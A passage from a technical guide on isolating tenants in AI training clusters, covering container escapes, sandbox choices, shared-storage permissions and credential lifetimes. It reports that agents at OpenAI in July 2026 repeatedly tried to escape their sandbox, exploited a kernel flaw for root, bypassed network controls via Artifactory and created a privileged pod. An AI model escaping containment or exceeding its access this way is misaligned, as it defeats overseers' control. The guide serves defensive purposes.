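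The security company Wiz then found CVE-2025-23266. Dataconomy's *A critical flaw in Nvidia's toolkit allows AI container escapes* (2025) explains that a privileged start-up step inherited environment variables from the image, so the image's author could influence what code that step loaded. The toolkit should have run the step with a clean environment. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) scores the flaw 9.0 and lists two fixed versions, toolkit 1.17.8 and version 25.3.1 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes. Wiz counts that GPU Operator version as affected, so a later one is the safer choice for an operator who can't settle the disagreement.

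A year later, another flaw involved the same kind of gap between check and use. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722* (2026) dates CVE-2026-24260 to 1 July 2026 and scores it at 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed, with no other mitigation that meets Red Hat's criteria.

Banning privileged containers wouldn't have stopped these attacks, because the toolkit also runs code as root for ordinary GPU containers. Allowing only signed images on GPU nodes would have kept out a stranger's image. The Container Device Interface also helps. The node prepares a fixed list of devices and files in advance, and the runtime adds only those. AVID says the interface was not affected by the 2024 flaw, and Wiz says it was not affected by the 2025 flaw from toolkit version 1.17.5 onward. Wiz had earlier used similar escapes to reach sensitive customer data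 at the AI hosting services Replicate and DigitalOcean.

### A known kernel flaw on OpenAI's node

Even a container with none of these weaknesses relies on the node's kernel. On 19 July 2026, agents inside an Artifactory container at OpenAI recognised that the node's kernel had a publicly known flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They downloaded an existing exploit, adapted it to the node and gained root, then moved through the connected systems.

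SIRP's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) gives the flaw's publication date as 4 July, so the node had gone unpatched for at most 15 days after that, which isn't unusual. Corgea (2026), a security company, says the flaw is in the code that sends UDP traffic over IPv6, and cites Red Hat's warning that it could allow container escape. CISA added the flaw to its list of those under active attack only on 27 August, more than five weeks after the agents had used it.

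Lists of urgent patches may not help much with such flaws. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, assessed 481 kernel flaws and concluded that none needed an emergency patch in general, though a few were urgent for particular systems. That may be reasonable for a server where only administrators can run programs, but on a cluster that runs strangers' code, an attacker already has the local access that many kernel flaws require.

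Patching a kernel normally means restarting the node, which interrupts any training run on it. Beam's main training run used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, and it typically took about an hour to return to nearly full speed after a restart. But the run recovered from 103 interruptions anyway, about five a day. An operator could replace some nodes' kernels during restarts like these, or update spare nodes first and move the job to them.

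Faster patching would still leave systems exposed to each flaw for a time, since nobody can patch a flaw before it is discovered. *CVE-2026-64531* (Gayathri G, October 2026) described a 13-year-old kernel flaw that let an ordinary local user become root, and a public demonstration was already available.

### Putting another kernel in between

Some container systems place a second kernel, or a program that acts like one, between the job and the node. Google's gVisor intercepts most of a container's system calls (the requests that programs make to a kernel) and handles them itself. It is written largely in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. Because gVisor still makes some calls to the node's kernel, *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates its isolation below that of a full virtual machine.

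Kata Containers runs each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, and engineers can keep using ordinary images. It supports several hypervisors, including Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker, which was built for micro-VMs. With either one, an attacker who exploits a Linux kernel flaw from inside a job gains root only in the guest virtual machine.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how much of the node's kernel such systems use by running the same small data-analysis program 100 times in each of five products. The table shows how many different system calls reached the node's kernel. Its start-up times come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which measured them on different hardware and presents a competing product, Edera.

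| System | Different calls to the node's kernel | Start-up time | GPU access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 62 | 0.57 s | Uses the node's driver |
| gVisor | 41 | 0.68 s | Forwards supported requests to the node's driver |
| Cloud Hypervisor, which Kata can use | 8 | 1.9 s for Kata, on another hypervisor program | Can give a whole GPU to the virtual machine |
| Firecracker | 13 | 2.4 s | Traditionally none |

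Fewer calls leave an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw, but the count doesn't measure how dangerous each call is. A different test by Andronchik and Lokhmakov seems to contradict the count. They checked which of 14 kernel features used in past attacks were reachable from inside each sandbox. gVisor exposed 5, Firecracker 7, the ordinary container 11 and the Cloud Hypervisor product 12. In a micro-VM, however, a reachable feature may belong to the guest's kernel, where a successful attack doesn't yet give control of the node. The Cloud Hypervisor product also gave its guests access to a virtualisation device, but the operator could remove that access.

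Their tests used default settings on one machine and excluded attacks between tenants. They also found products that were far behind on updates. One used a 399-day-old version of Firecracker by default, and another had used the same release of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025. A micro-VM moves much of the patching from the node's kernel to the hypervisor, so the hypervisor has to be kept up to date.

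Separate kernels don't stop every leak either. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points out that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of files stored on the node. Two containers may then share the node's in-memory cache of recently read files, and one can use it to learn something about the other's activity.

### What the extra isolation costs

Start-up time hardly matters for a training run that lasts three weeks. It could matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and each attempt may need a fresh sandbox. Beam went through more than 100 million attempts in about four weeks. If each had started one sandbox, choosing Kata over Docker would have added about 1.3 seconds per attempt, or roughly 36,000 hours in total. That is equivalent to having about 54 sandboxes starting up at all times during the four weeks, a small number for a fleet spanning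 more than 20 clusters.

Memory use can be a larger overhead. *CUA-Lite* (2026) used containers instead of virtual machines in a test of computer-using agents, and the containers needed a sixth of the memory and started in three-quarters of the time. Encrypting a virtual machine's memory adds further overhead. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) compared its own design with Confidential Containers, a system that uses such encryption, and found that Confidential Containers used about 2,075 MB of extra memory per pod and took 8.85 seconds to start.

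A hypervisor can give a virtual machine direct control of a physical GPU, which is known as passthrough. *MaLV-OS* (2025) compared training with passthrough against training directly on the same server, using one to eight GPUs. Training with passthrough took 13 per cent longer on average, and the overhead was higher for recent models on faster GPUs. Preparing data on virtual processors explains part of the delay. With a 13 per cent overhead, a 21.9-day run would take 24.7 days, though a result from eight GPUs may not hold for thousands.

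Compatibility can determine which kind of sandbox to use. Beam's engineers first ran all their practice sandboxes in gVisor, but a growing number of tasks failed or behaved slightly differently from how they would on Linux. They moved those tasks to Kata with Cloud Hypervisor, which runs a real Linux kernel. Virtual machines can be hard to run on rented cloud machines, many of which don't give customers access to the processor's virtualisation features. *CUA-Lite* gives this as one reason for using containers. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes sandboxes for training agents, ran its test micro-VMs directly on physical machines to avoid running one virtual machine inside another.

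### Hardened containers or virtual machines

Lighter hardening makes most sense where a trusted team runs its own code on whole nodes. The operator can remove unneeded capabilities, filter system calls, run containers in a user namespace and patch the kernel quickly. These measures use almost no GPU time and work on rented machines without virtualisation. If an attacker still gains root, the separate nodes limit the damage.

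OpenAI decided that this wasn't enough for its research sandboxes. On 20 July it required all of them to use micro-VMs, and it later set a lasting rule that high-risk or untrusted model code, including programs that a model writes and runs during training, must run in VM-based sandboxes. Isolation that many known kernel flaws can defeat was poorly suited to the agents in July, which had repeatedly tried to escape, shared what they learned and customised a public exploit.

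But a virtual machine alone wouldn't have contained the July incident. On 9 July, an agent gained root in the virtual machine that held its sandbox. OpenAI's outbound network controls then blocked its attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got through by exploiting Artifactory. The new rule therefore comes with two separate layers of network restrictions and tighter control of shared services.

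Virtual machines also fail. Sultan's list includes CVE-2026-53360, which lets an untrusted guest gain root on the node under one AMD memory-encryption system. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reported that the company's own red-team agents had escaped hardened virtual machines. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that OpenAI disclosed and fixed flaws in several virtual machine products as a result. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was advising against relying on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

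OpenAI said in August that the stricter environments had required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It hasn't separated the cost of the virtual machines from that of its other measures, so we can't tell whether the virtual machines alone were worth it. For uploads and model-written code, though, there is a strong case for an extra barrier even at the overheads above. Dataset conversion is an especially easy place to start because it doesn't need a GPU.

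### An admission policy

Kubernetes can enforce most of these choices through admission control. Its built-in Baseline and Restricted standards reject many dangerous pod settings, but the operator needs an additional policy to check digests and signatures. An attacker with full control of the cluster can change the policy, as OpenAI's agents could have done before they created a privileged pod in OpenAI's cluster. Admission control therefore works best against an attacker who has only an ordinary job or user account.

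A reasonable policy for a shared training cluster has seven rules:

1. Accept only images from the internal registry, requested by digest. Someone can move a tag or poison a cache, but the runtime will detect a changed digest.
2. Require a signature from the organisation's build service. A user can pin a malicious image as easily as a good one, and GPU start-up code handles the image with root privileges.
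3. Reject privileged containers, mounts of the node's directories and access to its processes, except for named system services. Any of these settings can expose the node or other tenants without a software flaw.
4. Reject host networking, except for approved training jobs on nodes with a single tenant. Such jobs may need a fast interconnect, and a dedicated node keeps them away from other tenants' local services.
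5. Require a user namespace, or a non-root user where the storage doesn't support one. An escaped process then doesn't start out as root on the node.
6. Require a virtual-machine runtime wherever jobs handle strangers' uploads or run model-written code. The operator should attach this rule to the team's Kubernetes namespace, because a submitter could leave a warning label off a job.
7. Reject new workloads if the policy service doesn't answer. Otherwise an attacker could disable every other rule by crashing it. The operator should run several copies, since an outage would also stop legitimate jobs from starting.

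## Mounting shared file systems

An admission policy limits what a job can do to its node, but most training jobs also read and write files on a server that many nodes share. In the 64-machine example, an attacker with root on one machine used that server to reach every team's checkpoints and token files.

### How an NFS server identifies a user

When a program opens a file on an NFS share, the node's kernel sends a request to the file server. By default, Linux uses a method called AUTH_SYS, in which each request includes the program's user ID, its main group and up to 16 other groups. The server compares these numbers with the file's owner and permissions, then grants or refuses the request.

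An AUTH_SYS request contains no proof that its user and group IDs are genuine. The request also includes the client machine's name, as Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* shows, but according to Myklebust and Lever's *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default*, the name doesn't have to match the real machine and servers typically ignore it. The server checks the machine's network address against a list of permitted clients, so AUTH_SYS is safe only while no attacker controls or can imitate a machine on that list.

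Noveck's *Security for the NFSv4 Protocols* (2026) describes AUTH_SYS as identifying users without authenticating them. Earlier NFS standards called it an optional means of authentication and didn't warn about the risk, which Noveck considers a mistake. The proposal, still a draft, would advise against using AUTH_SYS on unprotected connections but not forbid it, because many existing systems depend on it.

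### Why root squashing is not enough

Suppose Asha in team A has user ID 5001 and Ben in team B has user ID 5002. Ben's home directory on the shared server contains a token file that only he may read. An attacker takes over one of Asha's jobs and gains root on her node. The server uses root squashing, so it treats any request from root as coming from an unprivileged user.

| Identity of the attacker's program on Asha's node | User ID the server applies | Can it read Ben's token file? |
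|---|---|---|
| Asha (5001) | 5001 | No |
| Root (0) | An unprivileged ID | No |
| Ben (5002), after root switches to his ID | 5002 | Yes |

Root on a client node can switch to another user's ID without that user's password, even if the user has no job on the node. Red Hat's *File Permissions* confirms that a client's root user can reach any file on the share this way.

Root squashing is still worth keeping. Red Hat's *Do Not Use the no_root_squash Option* warns that without it, root on a client can change any file on the share and leave altered programs for other users to run. Squashing stops an attacker with root on a client from acting as root on the share, though not as any other user, so an administrator can protect shared software by making root its owner and letting nobody else write to it. If an ordinary "software manager" account owns the files instead, the attacker can switch to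 that account's ID and change them.

On Kubernetes, an attacker may not need root on the node. If a pod can mount the share and its spec sets the user ID to 5002, it has Ben's access. Kubernetes' Restricted standard rejects user ID 0 but accepts 5002, so the operator needs an extra admission rule that limits each team's namespace to that team's user and group IDs.

TLS, the protocol that protects secure websites, can also protect NFS connections. If both sides have certificates, the server can verify which machine sent a request, so an attacker can't gain access just by taking over a permitted address. But Myklebust and Lever explain that the server can't use the machine's certificate to authenticate a user. TLS therefore wouldn't protect Ben's file from the attacker on Asha's node, which is a genuine, permitted machine.

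### Theft, sabotage and code execution

An attacker with read-only access to another tenant's files can still steal data and credentials. Home directories often hold token files for model hubs, cloud storage and experiment trackers. Copying them changes nothing on the server, so the owner may not notice. Guo and colleagues add that file names, authors and dates can be sensitive even if the contents stay secret.

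An attacker with write access can also sabotage another team's work. Small changes to a dataset's labels or a checkpoint's weights could spoil a model without causing an error. Deleting the files would be more obvious, but the loss may be permanent, because HPC centres often don't back up users' data by default.

Write access can also let an attacker run code in another tenant's job. Teams often install a Python environment once on shared storage and use it in many jobs. If an attacker can change a library there, every job that imports it runs the attacker's code with that job's user ID and credentials. The attacker doesn't need root on any machine, because careless file permissions are enough. Running tenants on separate nodes doesn't prevent the attack, because the victim's job loads the code onto its own node.

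Checkpoints that use pickle carry the same risk, since loading one can run code. Training programs often load the latest checkpoint automatically after a failure, so in a run interrupted as often as Beam's, the job might soon load a checkpoint that an attacker had replaced.

Making a checkpoint file read-only may not stop someone from replacing it. On Linux, anyone who can write to a directory can normally delete a file in it and put another in its place, so the operator has to protect the directory too. A team that loads another team's checkpoint should convert and inspect it as it would a stranger's model.

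### Separate exports for each tenant

The simplest strong control is to give each tenant its own export and let only that tenant's machines mount it. According to *exports(5)*, the Linux manual page for NFS exports, each export has its own options and access list. An attacker with root on team A's machine can still claim to be any user, but they find only team A's files on the export.

In the example with 64 machines, this change alone cuts the number of assets reachable from a team A job from ten to two. It helps less against an attack that starts in team C, because that team's automation token still gives control of the registry and the cluster API.

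Three conditions have to hold for this to work:

- The network must prevent one machine from taking another's address.
- Each tenant's export should be on its own file system on the server. If the exports are only directories on one file system, Linux servers by default don't check that a requested file is inside the exported directory, so a modified client may be able to reach files outside it.
- Each node must belong to one tenant at a time. A scheduler that runs any tenant's job on any node has to change the access list between tenants, or the operator has to divide the nodes permanently and accept that some will stand idle.

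### Shared datasets and separate outputs

When a dataset is too large to copy for every tenant, the operator can put one copy on a read-only export that every tenant's machines may mount, and add new data only through the intake service. The server has to enforce read-only access, because root on a node can undo a read-only setting made there. For read-only exports, Red Hat also suggests considering an option that treats every client user as unprivileged.

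A shared read-only export prevents tampering from the training nodes but not theft, since every tenant can read the whole dataset. It suits public data, but medical records or licensed text need a separate export that only the approved group's machines can mount.

Each job should write to its own output directory. A separate service can then copy finished checkpoints to a read-only area for other teams and record their hashes where training jobs can't change them. Under AUTH_SYS, separate directories within one export protect against mistakes and compromised ordinary jobs, but not against anyone with root on a node that mounts the export.

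The `nosuid` mount option adds a little more protection. It makes a node ignore the setuid bit on programs from the share, which would otherwise make them run as their owner rather than as the person who starts them. An attacker therefore can't use one machine to leave a program on the share that gives an ordinary user root on another. The operator can normally turn this option on for every shared mount.

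The no-exec option stops the node from running programs directly from the share. It does little against an altered Python script or checkpoint, because the Python interpreter on the node's own disk can still read the file and run the code in it. No-exec also blocks loading compiled libraries from the share, which PyTorch needs, so it suits data and checkpoint mounts but not software environments. Anyone with root access on the node can remove both options.

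### Kerberos for NFS

Kerberos, a network login system, replaces an unverified user number with a ticket. A user proves their identity to a central ticket server, which issues a ticket that expires. When the user's job opens a file, the node uses the ticket to prove to the file server that the request comes from that user. Red Hat's *NFS security with AUTH_GSS* explains that the server no longer depends on the node to report the user correctly.

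An attacker with root on Asha's node can still switch to user ID 5002, but the server refuses the request without Ben's ticket. But if Ben has a job on the same node, the attacker can take his ticket from there. Kerberos therefore limits the attacker to impersonating users with tickets on that node, rather than any user on the file server. If each node runs only one tenant's jobs, those users all belong to the same tenant.

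NFS can use Kerberos at three levels of protection: krb5 authenticates users, krb5i also detects changes to data in transit, and krb5p also encrypts that data. An export can accept several authentication methods, so if an operator leaves AUTH_SYS enabled for older machines, an attacker can choose it and avoid needing a Kerberos ticket. The NFS manual that Arch Linux publishes describes a compromise for such machines, which is to make the export read-only for AUTH_SYS and writable for Kerberos. An attacker using AUTH_SYS then can't change the files but can still copy them.

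Long training runs outlast Kerberos tickets. Microsoft's Active Directory, which many organisations use to issue them, by default makes tickets valid for ten hours and lets users renew them for seven days. Once the ticket expires, the server refuses further requests, and the job may fail while saving a checkpoint. There are several ways to deal with this:

- **Renew the ticket automatically.** This works for jobs shorter than the renewal limit. Raising the limit to a month would cover a run like Beam's, but would also give a thief up to a month of access.
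- **Store a key file with the job.** The job can then get new tickets for as long as it runs. Anyone who copies the file can do the same until the key changes, so the key should belong to a special account that can reach only that project's files.
- **Have the scheduler deliver new tickets.** Users don't need to store keys, but the service that delivers the tickets can act as any user with a running job. An attacker who took it over would have the same power.

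For a large centre, the scheduler service is usually the best choice, because administrators can protect one service in the management zone more closely than key files in hundreds of home directories. Some centres avoid the problem by not asking users to re-authenticate. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) write in the NIST draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* that HPC systems often set the time before re-authentication to infinity. That keeps jobs running, but an attacker may be able to use a stolen session until it ends.

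Kerberos also takes a lot of work to administer. Myklebust and Lever point out that administrators must give keys to every client machine, including temporary ones. A cloud cluster that adds and removes nodes every hour needs an automatic way to issue those keys, and an attacker could misuse it to enrol their own machine.

### The cost of encryption

Encrypting file traffic takes processor time. According to Myklebust and Lever, Kerberos encryption is hard to offload to hardware because it uses keys tied to individual users, and no hardware that could do this was on the market when they wrote. They expected hardware support to be more practical for TLS, but their TLS standard doesn't cover the remote direct memory access (RDMA) that many training clusters use.

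The slowdown from encryption depends on the processors, the network and the size of the reads, so an operator has to measure it on their own cluster. Suppose a job saves a 2,000 GB checkpoint every hour at 20 GB per second and stops training during each save. The save takes 100 seconds, or 2.8 per cent of the hour. If encryption reduced the speed by 30 per cent, it would take 143 seconds, or 4.0 per cent. The job would lose another 1.2 per cent of each hour, which may be acceptable. It could lose more time if the GPUs also had to wait for training data.

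Guo, Licata and colleagues write in their draft that encrypting traffic inside an HPC system may not be practical, and suggest using private networks with no route to the outside instead. NIST (2026) has since published the final version. A private network keeps outsiders away from the traffic, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has root on a connected node. An operator can also use krb5 or krb5i for most files and encrypt only the sensitive ones. The file server still authenticates every user, but anyone who can intercept the traffic can read the files sent unencrypted.

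### Isolation in Lustre

The parallel file system Lustre can separate tenants with node maps, which are sets of rules for groups of client machines. A node map can confine its clients to one directory, translate their user IDs and limit what their root users can do. According to Lustre Wiki's *UID/GID Mapping*, it can also force them to mount the file system read-only and turn on audit logging for selected clients.

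The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) describes a setup that denies access to any machine without a node map and gives each tenant a directory and a range of 100,000 user IDs. Lustre adds 100,000 to every ID from tenant 1's nodes and 200,000 to every ID from tenant 2's. If Ben's team is tenant 2 and his ID is 5002, his files belong to user 205,002. An attacker with root on a tenant 1 node who claims to be user 5002 becomes user 105,002. As long as the node map also denies IDs outside the tenant's range, the attacker can't reach Ben's files by claiming a different ID.

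Keeping tenants' files separate depends on the server assigning each machine to the right tenant, which it normally does by network address. *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) gives two ways to trust those addresses. Either users must not have root on the client machines, or each machine must prove its identity with Kerberos or a shared key. An operator planning for an attacker with root can't rely on the first. With shared keys, the server looks up the tenant for the machine's address and checks that the machine holds that tenant's key, so it refuses an attacker who takes another tenant's address but lacks that key.

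Developers are working on a version that identifies tenants by key alone. Operators could then move a node between tenants without updating lists of addresses. But a stolen key would work from any machine that could reach the Lustre servers, unless the operator had banned that machine's address. Buisson described the feature as unfinished in September 2025, and the Lustre Collective lists it among changes for version 2.18 or later.

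Node maps also take work to manage. The Sanger Institute's *Secure Lustre white paper 2.0* (2021) reports that the institute needed one for each of its nearly 200 projects, but its supplier then supported only 32 per file system. OpenStack's *Lustre driver* can now create the maps automatically as administrators grant access. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Buisson, 2024) reports that a change can take tens of seconds to reach the whole system. A scheduler that moves a node to another tenant should therefore disconnect the node from Lustre and wait until the change has reached the whole system before starting the next job.

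Many newer AI clusters instead mount the whole Lustre file system on every node and show each container only its tenant's directory. This lets tenants share nodes, but the Lustre Collective warns that isolation then depends entirely on the containers. An attacker who escapes a container reaches a node with every tenant's files mounted. A cloud provider can also give each tenant a separate file system and separate nodes, which is the strongest arrangement but needs the most equipment and management.

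### Object storage

An object store avoids the problem with AUTH_SYS because each request carries a credential that the storage service checks. The operator can give a job a temporary credential that lets it read one dataset and write new checkpoints to one path, but not delete or overwrite old ones. An attacker with root on the node then gets only the credentials of the jobs running there, provided the node has no broader credential of its own.

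Training programs that expect ordinary files may need changes to read from an object store, and reading many small objects can be slow. Some operators mount the object store as a file system. If that mount uses one powerful credential for the whole node, it has the same weakness as a shared file system. Large jobs can instead copy their data to the node's local disk before training, as long as the operator erases the disk before another tenant uses it.

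### The node's own directories

Mounting a node's own directory into a container is riskier than mounting a network file system. A separate server checks each request to a network mount and can squash root or refuse all writes. Only the node's kernel checks access to a local directory, and it treats root in an ordinary container as root on the node.

A local path can also lead to network storage. If a node mounts the whole Lustre file system, a user who can choose which local directory to mount in a container can mount another tenant's data. The admission rule against mounting the node's directories prevents this. A storage service can instead select the directory based on the tenant's identity.

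### Checks an auditor can make

An auditor can test much of this from an ordinary job, using two test tenants and harmless files. An ordinary job can't test whether the server would accept a false user ID from root, so the auditor should try to access the other tenant's file again from a spare node with root access. Per-tenant exports, Kerberos or Lustre node maps should still block this.

| Check from an ordinary job | Result on a well-configured cluster |
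|---|---|
| List the mounted file systems and their options | Only the tenant's own storage and approved shared data appear, and the no-setuid option is on |
| Read a test token file in the other tenant's home directory | The path doesn't exist or the server denies access |
| Create a file in a shared dataset or software environment | The server refuses the write |
| Replace a test checkpoint in the other tenant's output directory | The server refuses, and the file's hash stays the same |
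| Read a Kerberos-protected file without a ticket | The server denies access and doesn't fall back to AUTH_SYS |
| Request a pod with the other tenant's user ID | Admission control rejects the pod |
| Request a pod that mounts a directory from the node | Admission control rejects the pod |
| Use the job's object-store credential to read the other tenant's data or delete an old checkpoint | The storage service refuses both requests |
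| Run a test job for longer than a ticket's lifetime | The job still saves its checkpoint, and no long-term key is readable by other users |

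## Issuing and storing credentials

A job with a temporary credential for one dataset may also hold several other credentials that give much wider access. Researchers store these in the job so that programs can download models, record results and save checkpoints without anyone typing a password, but hostile code in the job can also use them.

### What a typical job can read

An operator can start by listing every credential that an ordinary job can read, with who can use it, for what and for how long. The table shows a typical list, in which a bucket is a named storage area in an object store.

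| Credential | Who can use a copy | What it allows | How long it usually works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-hub token | Anyone on the internet | Downloading the owner's private models and, with write access, replacing them | Until someone revokes it |
| Experiment-tracker token | Anyone who can reach the tracker | Reading and altering training records, and often stored models | Until someone revokes it |
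| Cloud access key | Anyone on the internet | Anything from reading one bucket to controlling a whole cloud account | Until someone disables it |
| SSH private key | Anyone who can reach a machine that accepts it and knows its passphrase, if it has one | Logging in as the researcher | Until every such machine stops accepting it |
| Kubernetes configuration file | Anyone who can reach the API server | Acting as the researcher in the cluster | From minutes to a year or more, depending on the credential inside |
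| Service-account token | Anyone who can reach the API server | Acting as the pod in the cluster | Until the token expires or the pod ends |
| Node credentials from the metadata service | Anyone on the internet | Whatever the operator lets the node do in the cloud | Typically one to six hours, but the job can request more |

Many of these credentials reach the job through environment variables. By default, Slurm copies the variables from a researcher's login session into each job, so a token set at login goes into every job that person submits. Programs pass their variables to any program they start, and error reports sometimes record them. A file is a little better because the operator can mount it in a single container and replace its contents while the job runs, but hostile code running under the same user ID can read either.

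A job with no secrets in its files or variables can still obtain the node's credentials if it can contact the metadata service, which requires no password.

Kubernetes puts a service-account token in every pod by default, with a nominal lifetime of about an hour. To avoid breaking old programs, however, the API server's default settings accept these automatic tokens for up to a year, as long as the pod still exists. Someone who steals one from a three-week training run may therefore be able to use it until the run ends. Administrators can also create tokens that never expire. van Klinken (2026) writes in *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* that service-account tokens are typically valid indefinitely, but this describes the older kind.

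A Kubernetes configuration file may contain a client certificate, often valid for a year. Kubernetes has no built-in way to revoke a single certificate, so if one is stolen, the administrator has to remove that user's permissions or replace the certificate authority that issued it.

### The October 2026 attacks on stored credentials

In October 2026, attackers broke into platforms where programmers build and host AI applications. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted at least 14 platforms that disclosed incidents in October and early November. According to public reports, the attackers searched for stored environment variables, especially keys to AI models. Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and too little evidence to blame one group.

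In the incident at Fireworks AI, which hosts AI models, someone used internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts, according to the company's bulletin. Training clusters also run evaluation jobs. The company found no evidence that the intruder had reached models, training data or queries. Northflank, a hosting platform, gave its customers a broader warning on its status page, quoted in KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026): "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted."

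Encrypting stored variables doesn't prevent this kind of theft if the attacker can reach the service that decrypts them, and a platform has to decrypt variables before passing them to a customer's program. UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack* reports that attackers may have accessed encrypted variables at Railway, another hosting platform, and in some cases their decrypted contents. Encryption does protect the data on a stolen disk or backup, but operators who run their own Kubernetes control plane have to turn it on themselves for the secrets in etcd.

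On 27 August 2026, an attacker broke into the hosting platform Zeabur through a flaw in one user's public service (Lin, 2026, *Zeabur August 2026 security incident*). The separation between the tenant's program and the platform failed, and the attacker reached the shared cluster's internal network, the platform's accounts, its AWS account and its production environment. The attacker also read part of a database that included projects' environment variables. Zeabur appears in Wiz's October count, possibly because of the same intrusion, and Infobae reports that the company is closing down because of its incident.

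A breach of Brev, NVIDIA's cloud development platform, may have exposed SSH keys that Brev had set up to access customers' virtual machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, the unauthorised activity lasted from 4 to 20 October. NVIDIA replaced the keys and found no evidence of misuse, but it hasn't explained how the attackers got in or said whether they reached customers' data.

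SSH certificates would have made a theft like this less serious. A server accepts a certificate only until its expiry time, so a copy made on 4 October could have been useless the next day. An attacker who stayed on the platform for 16 days could still have stolen new certificates as Brev issued them, and the signing key would have been a more valuable target than any single certificate.

### Keys that can create identities

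An attacker who steals a signing key can make tokens for anyone, as could have happened at Hugging Face, while a stolen token gives them the rights of only one user or program. With public-key signatures, the service that issues tokens signs them with a private key, and other services check them with the matching public key. The public key can't create signatures, so the operator has to protect only the one machine or signing service that holds the private key.

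MUNGE, the service Slurm commonly uses to check users' identities with a shared key, has no such division. When a researcher submits a job, MUNGE on the login node gets the researcher's user ID from the kernel. It puts the ID and the time in a short message protected with the shared key. MUNGE on the controller checks the message with the same key, then passes the ID to Slurm. By default, the message expires after five minutes, and MUNGE rejects any attempt to reuse it.

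Every machine needs the key to check messages, so an attacker with root on any of them can create messages for any user. A Slurm cluster with 64 compute nodes and one controller has at least 65 copies of the key. The five-minute limit doesn't help, because an attacker who has read one copy can create a new message at any time.

In February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer disclosed a flaw that could let a local attacker without root extract key material from the service's memory and then impersonate any user. *CVE-2026-25506* (Dunlap, 2026) attributes this to unsafe handling of an oversized length field in incoming messages. The flaw affects versions 0.5 to 0.5.17 and has a severity score of 7.7 out of 10. A security audit found it, and Dunlap knew of no attacks that used it. As with kernel flaws, anyone who can run a job on the cluster already has the local access the attack requires.

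Version 0.5.18 fixes the flaw, but a key copied before the update still works afterwards. Dunlap therefore advises sites to generate new keys as well. OSG (2026), a consortium of research computing centres, warns that changing keys requires stopping MUNGE across the whole cluster, which affects running jobs that need to authenticate. Both leave the timing to each site. A centre that runs jobs for strangers has more reason to interrupt a training run to change keys than one with a few trusted users.

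The operator can make the MUNGE key harder to steal by letting only MUNGE's service account read it and by keeping it out of container images and shared backups. Each cluster should have its own key. Most job containers don't need access to MUNGE, although centres sometimes provide it so that researchers can submit more jobs from inside the container. These measures don't protect the key from someone with root access on a node, so tenants who might attack one another need separate Slurm clusters or strong isolation between their jobs and the node.

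### How much a short lifetime helps

If a token is equally likely to be stolen at any moment of its life, it will have half its lifetime left on average when it is stolen. A thief would then have an average of 45 days to use a 90-day token, which is 2,160 times the 30 minutes they would have with a one-hour token.

Two thefts that Wiz traced from the October attacks give some idea of how quickly criminals use stolen keys. According to Infobae, someone tested each key with a single request about 30 minutes after the theft. Heavy use began on the fourth day in one case and after seven days in the other. The table applies these delays to tokens with four different lifetimes, again assuming theft at a random moment.

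| Token's lifetime | Average time left | Chance it still works after 30 minutes | After 4 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | Over 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | Over 99% | 43% | 0% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Even a one-day token would have expired before the heavy use began. The thieves made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, in the first case and about 1.7 million in 13 hours in the second. Wiz put the combined cost at more than $100,000 at list prices. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) also reports that some groups used credentials months after others had stolen them, by which time many 90-day tokens would have expired.

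If most tokens expired quickly, thieves would probably act sooner, and some thieves already act quickly. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case that Google's researchers investigated, in which a thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. At that average rate, half an hour of use would cost about $60,000, so an account that can run up large bills needs a spending limit as well as short-lived tokens.

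A token may also be stolen while it is new, because malware in a Python package may run as soon as the job starts. A job that renews its token early never holds one that is about to expire. If it renews a one-hour token after 48 minutes, a token stolen at a random moment remains valid for another 12 to 60 minutes, or 36 on average.

A short token lifetime does little against an attacker who is still inside the job, because they can renew the token whenever the job can. An attacker who takes over a 21.9-day run like Beam's on the first day has about three weeks of access, even with one-hour tokens. But they have to keep their program running in the job, where monitoring may detect it, and they lose access soon after the job ends.

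An attacker can also use a short-lived token to create a longer-lasting credential. Help Net Security reports that some intruders created extra accounts to keep their access and disguised one as an internal billing tool. A training job's role should therefore not let the job create users, access keys or tokens for other accounts.

### How long fixed keys survive

Many fixed keys last much longer than 90 days. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that, of 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public over the previous four years, 88 per cent still worked when tested in August 2026. AWS gave a creation date for 2,903 of the working keys, and their median age was 1,831 days, or about five years.

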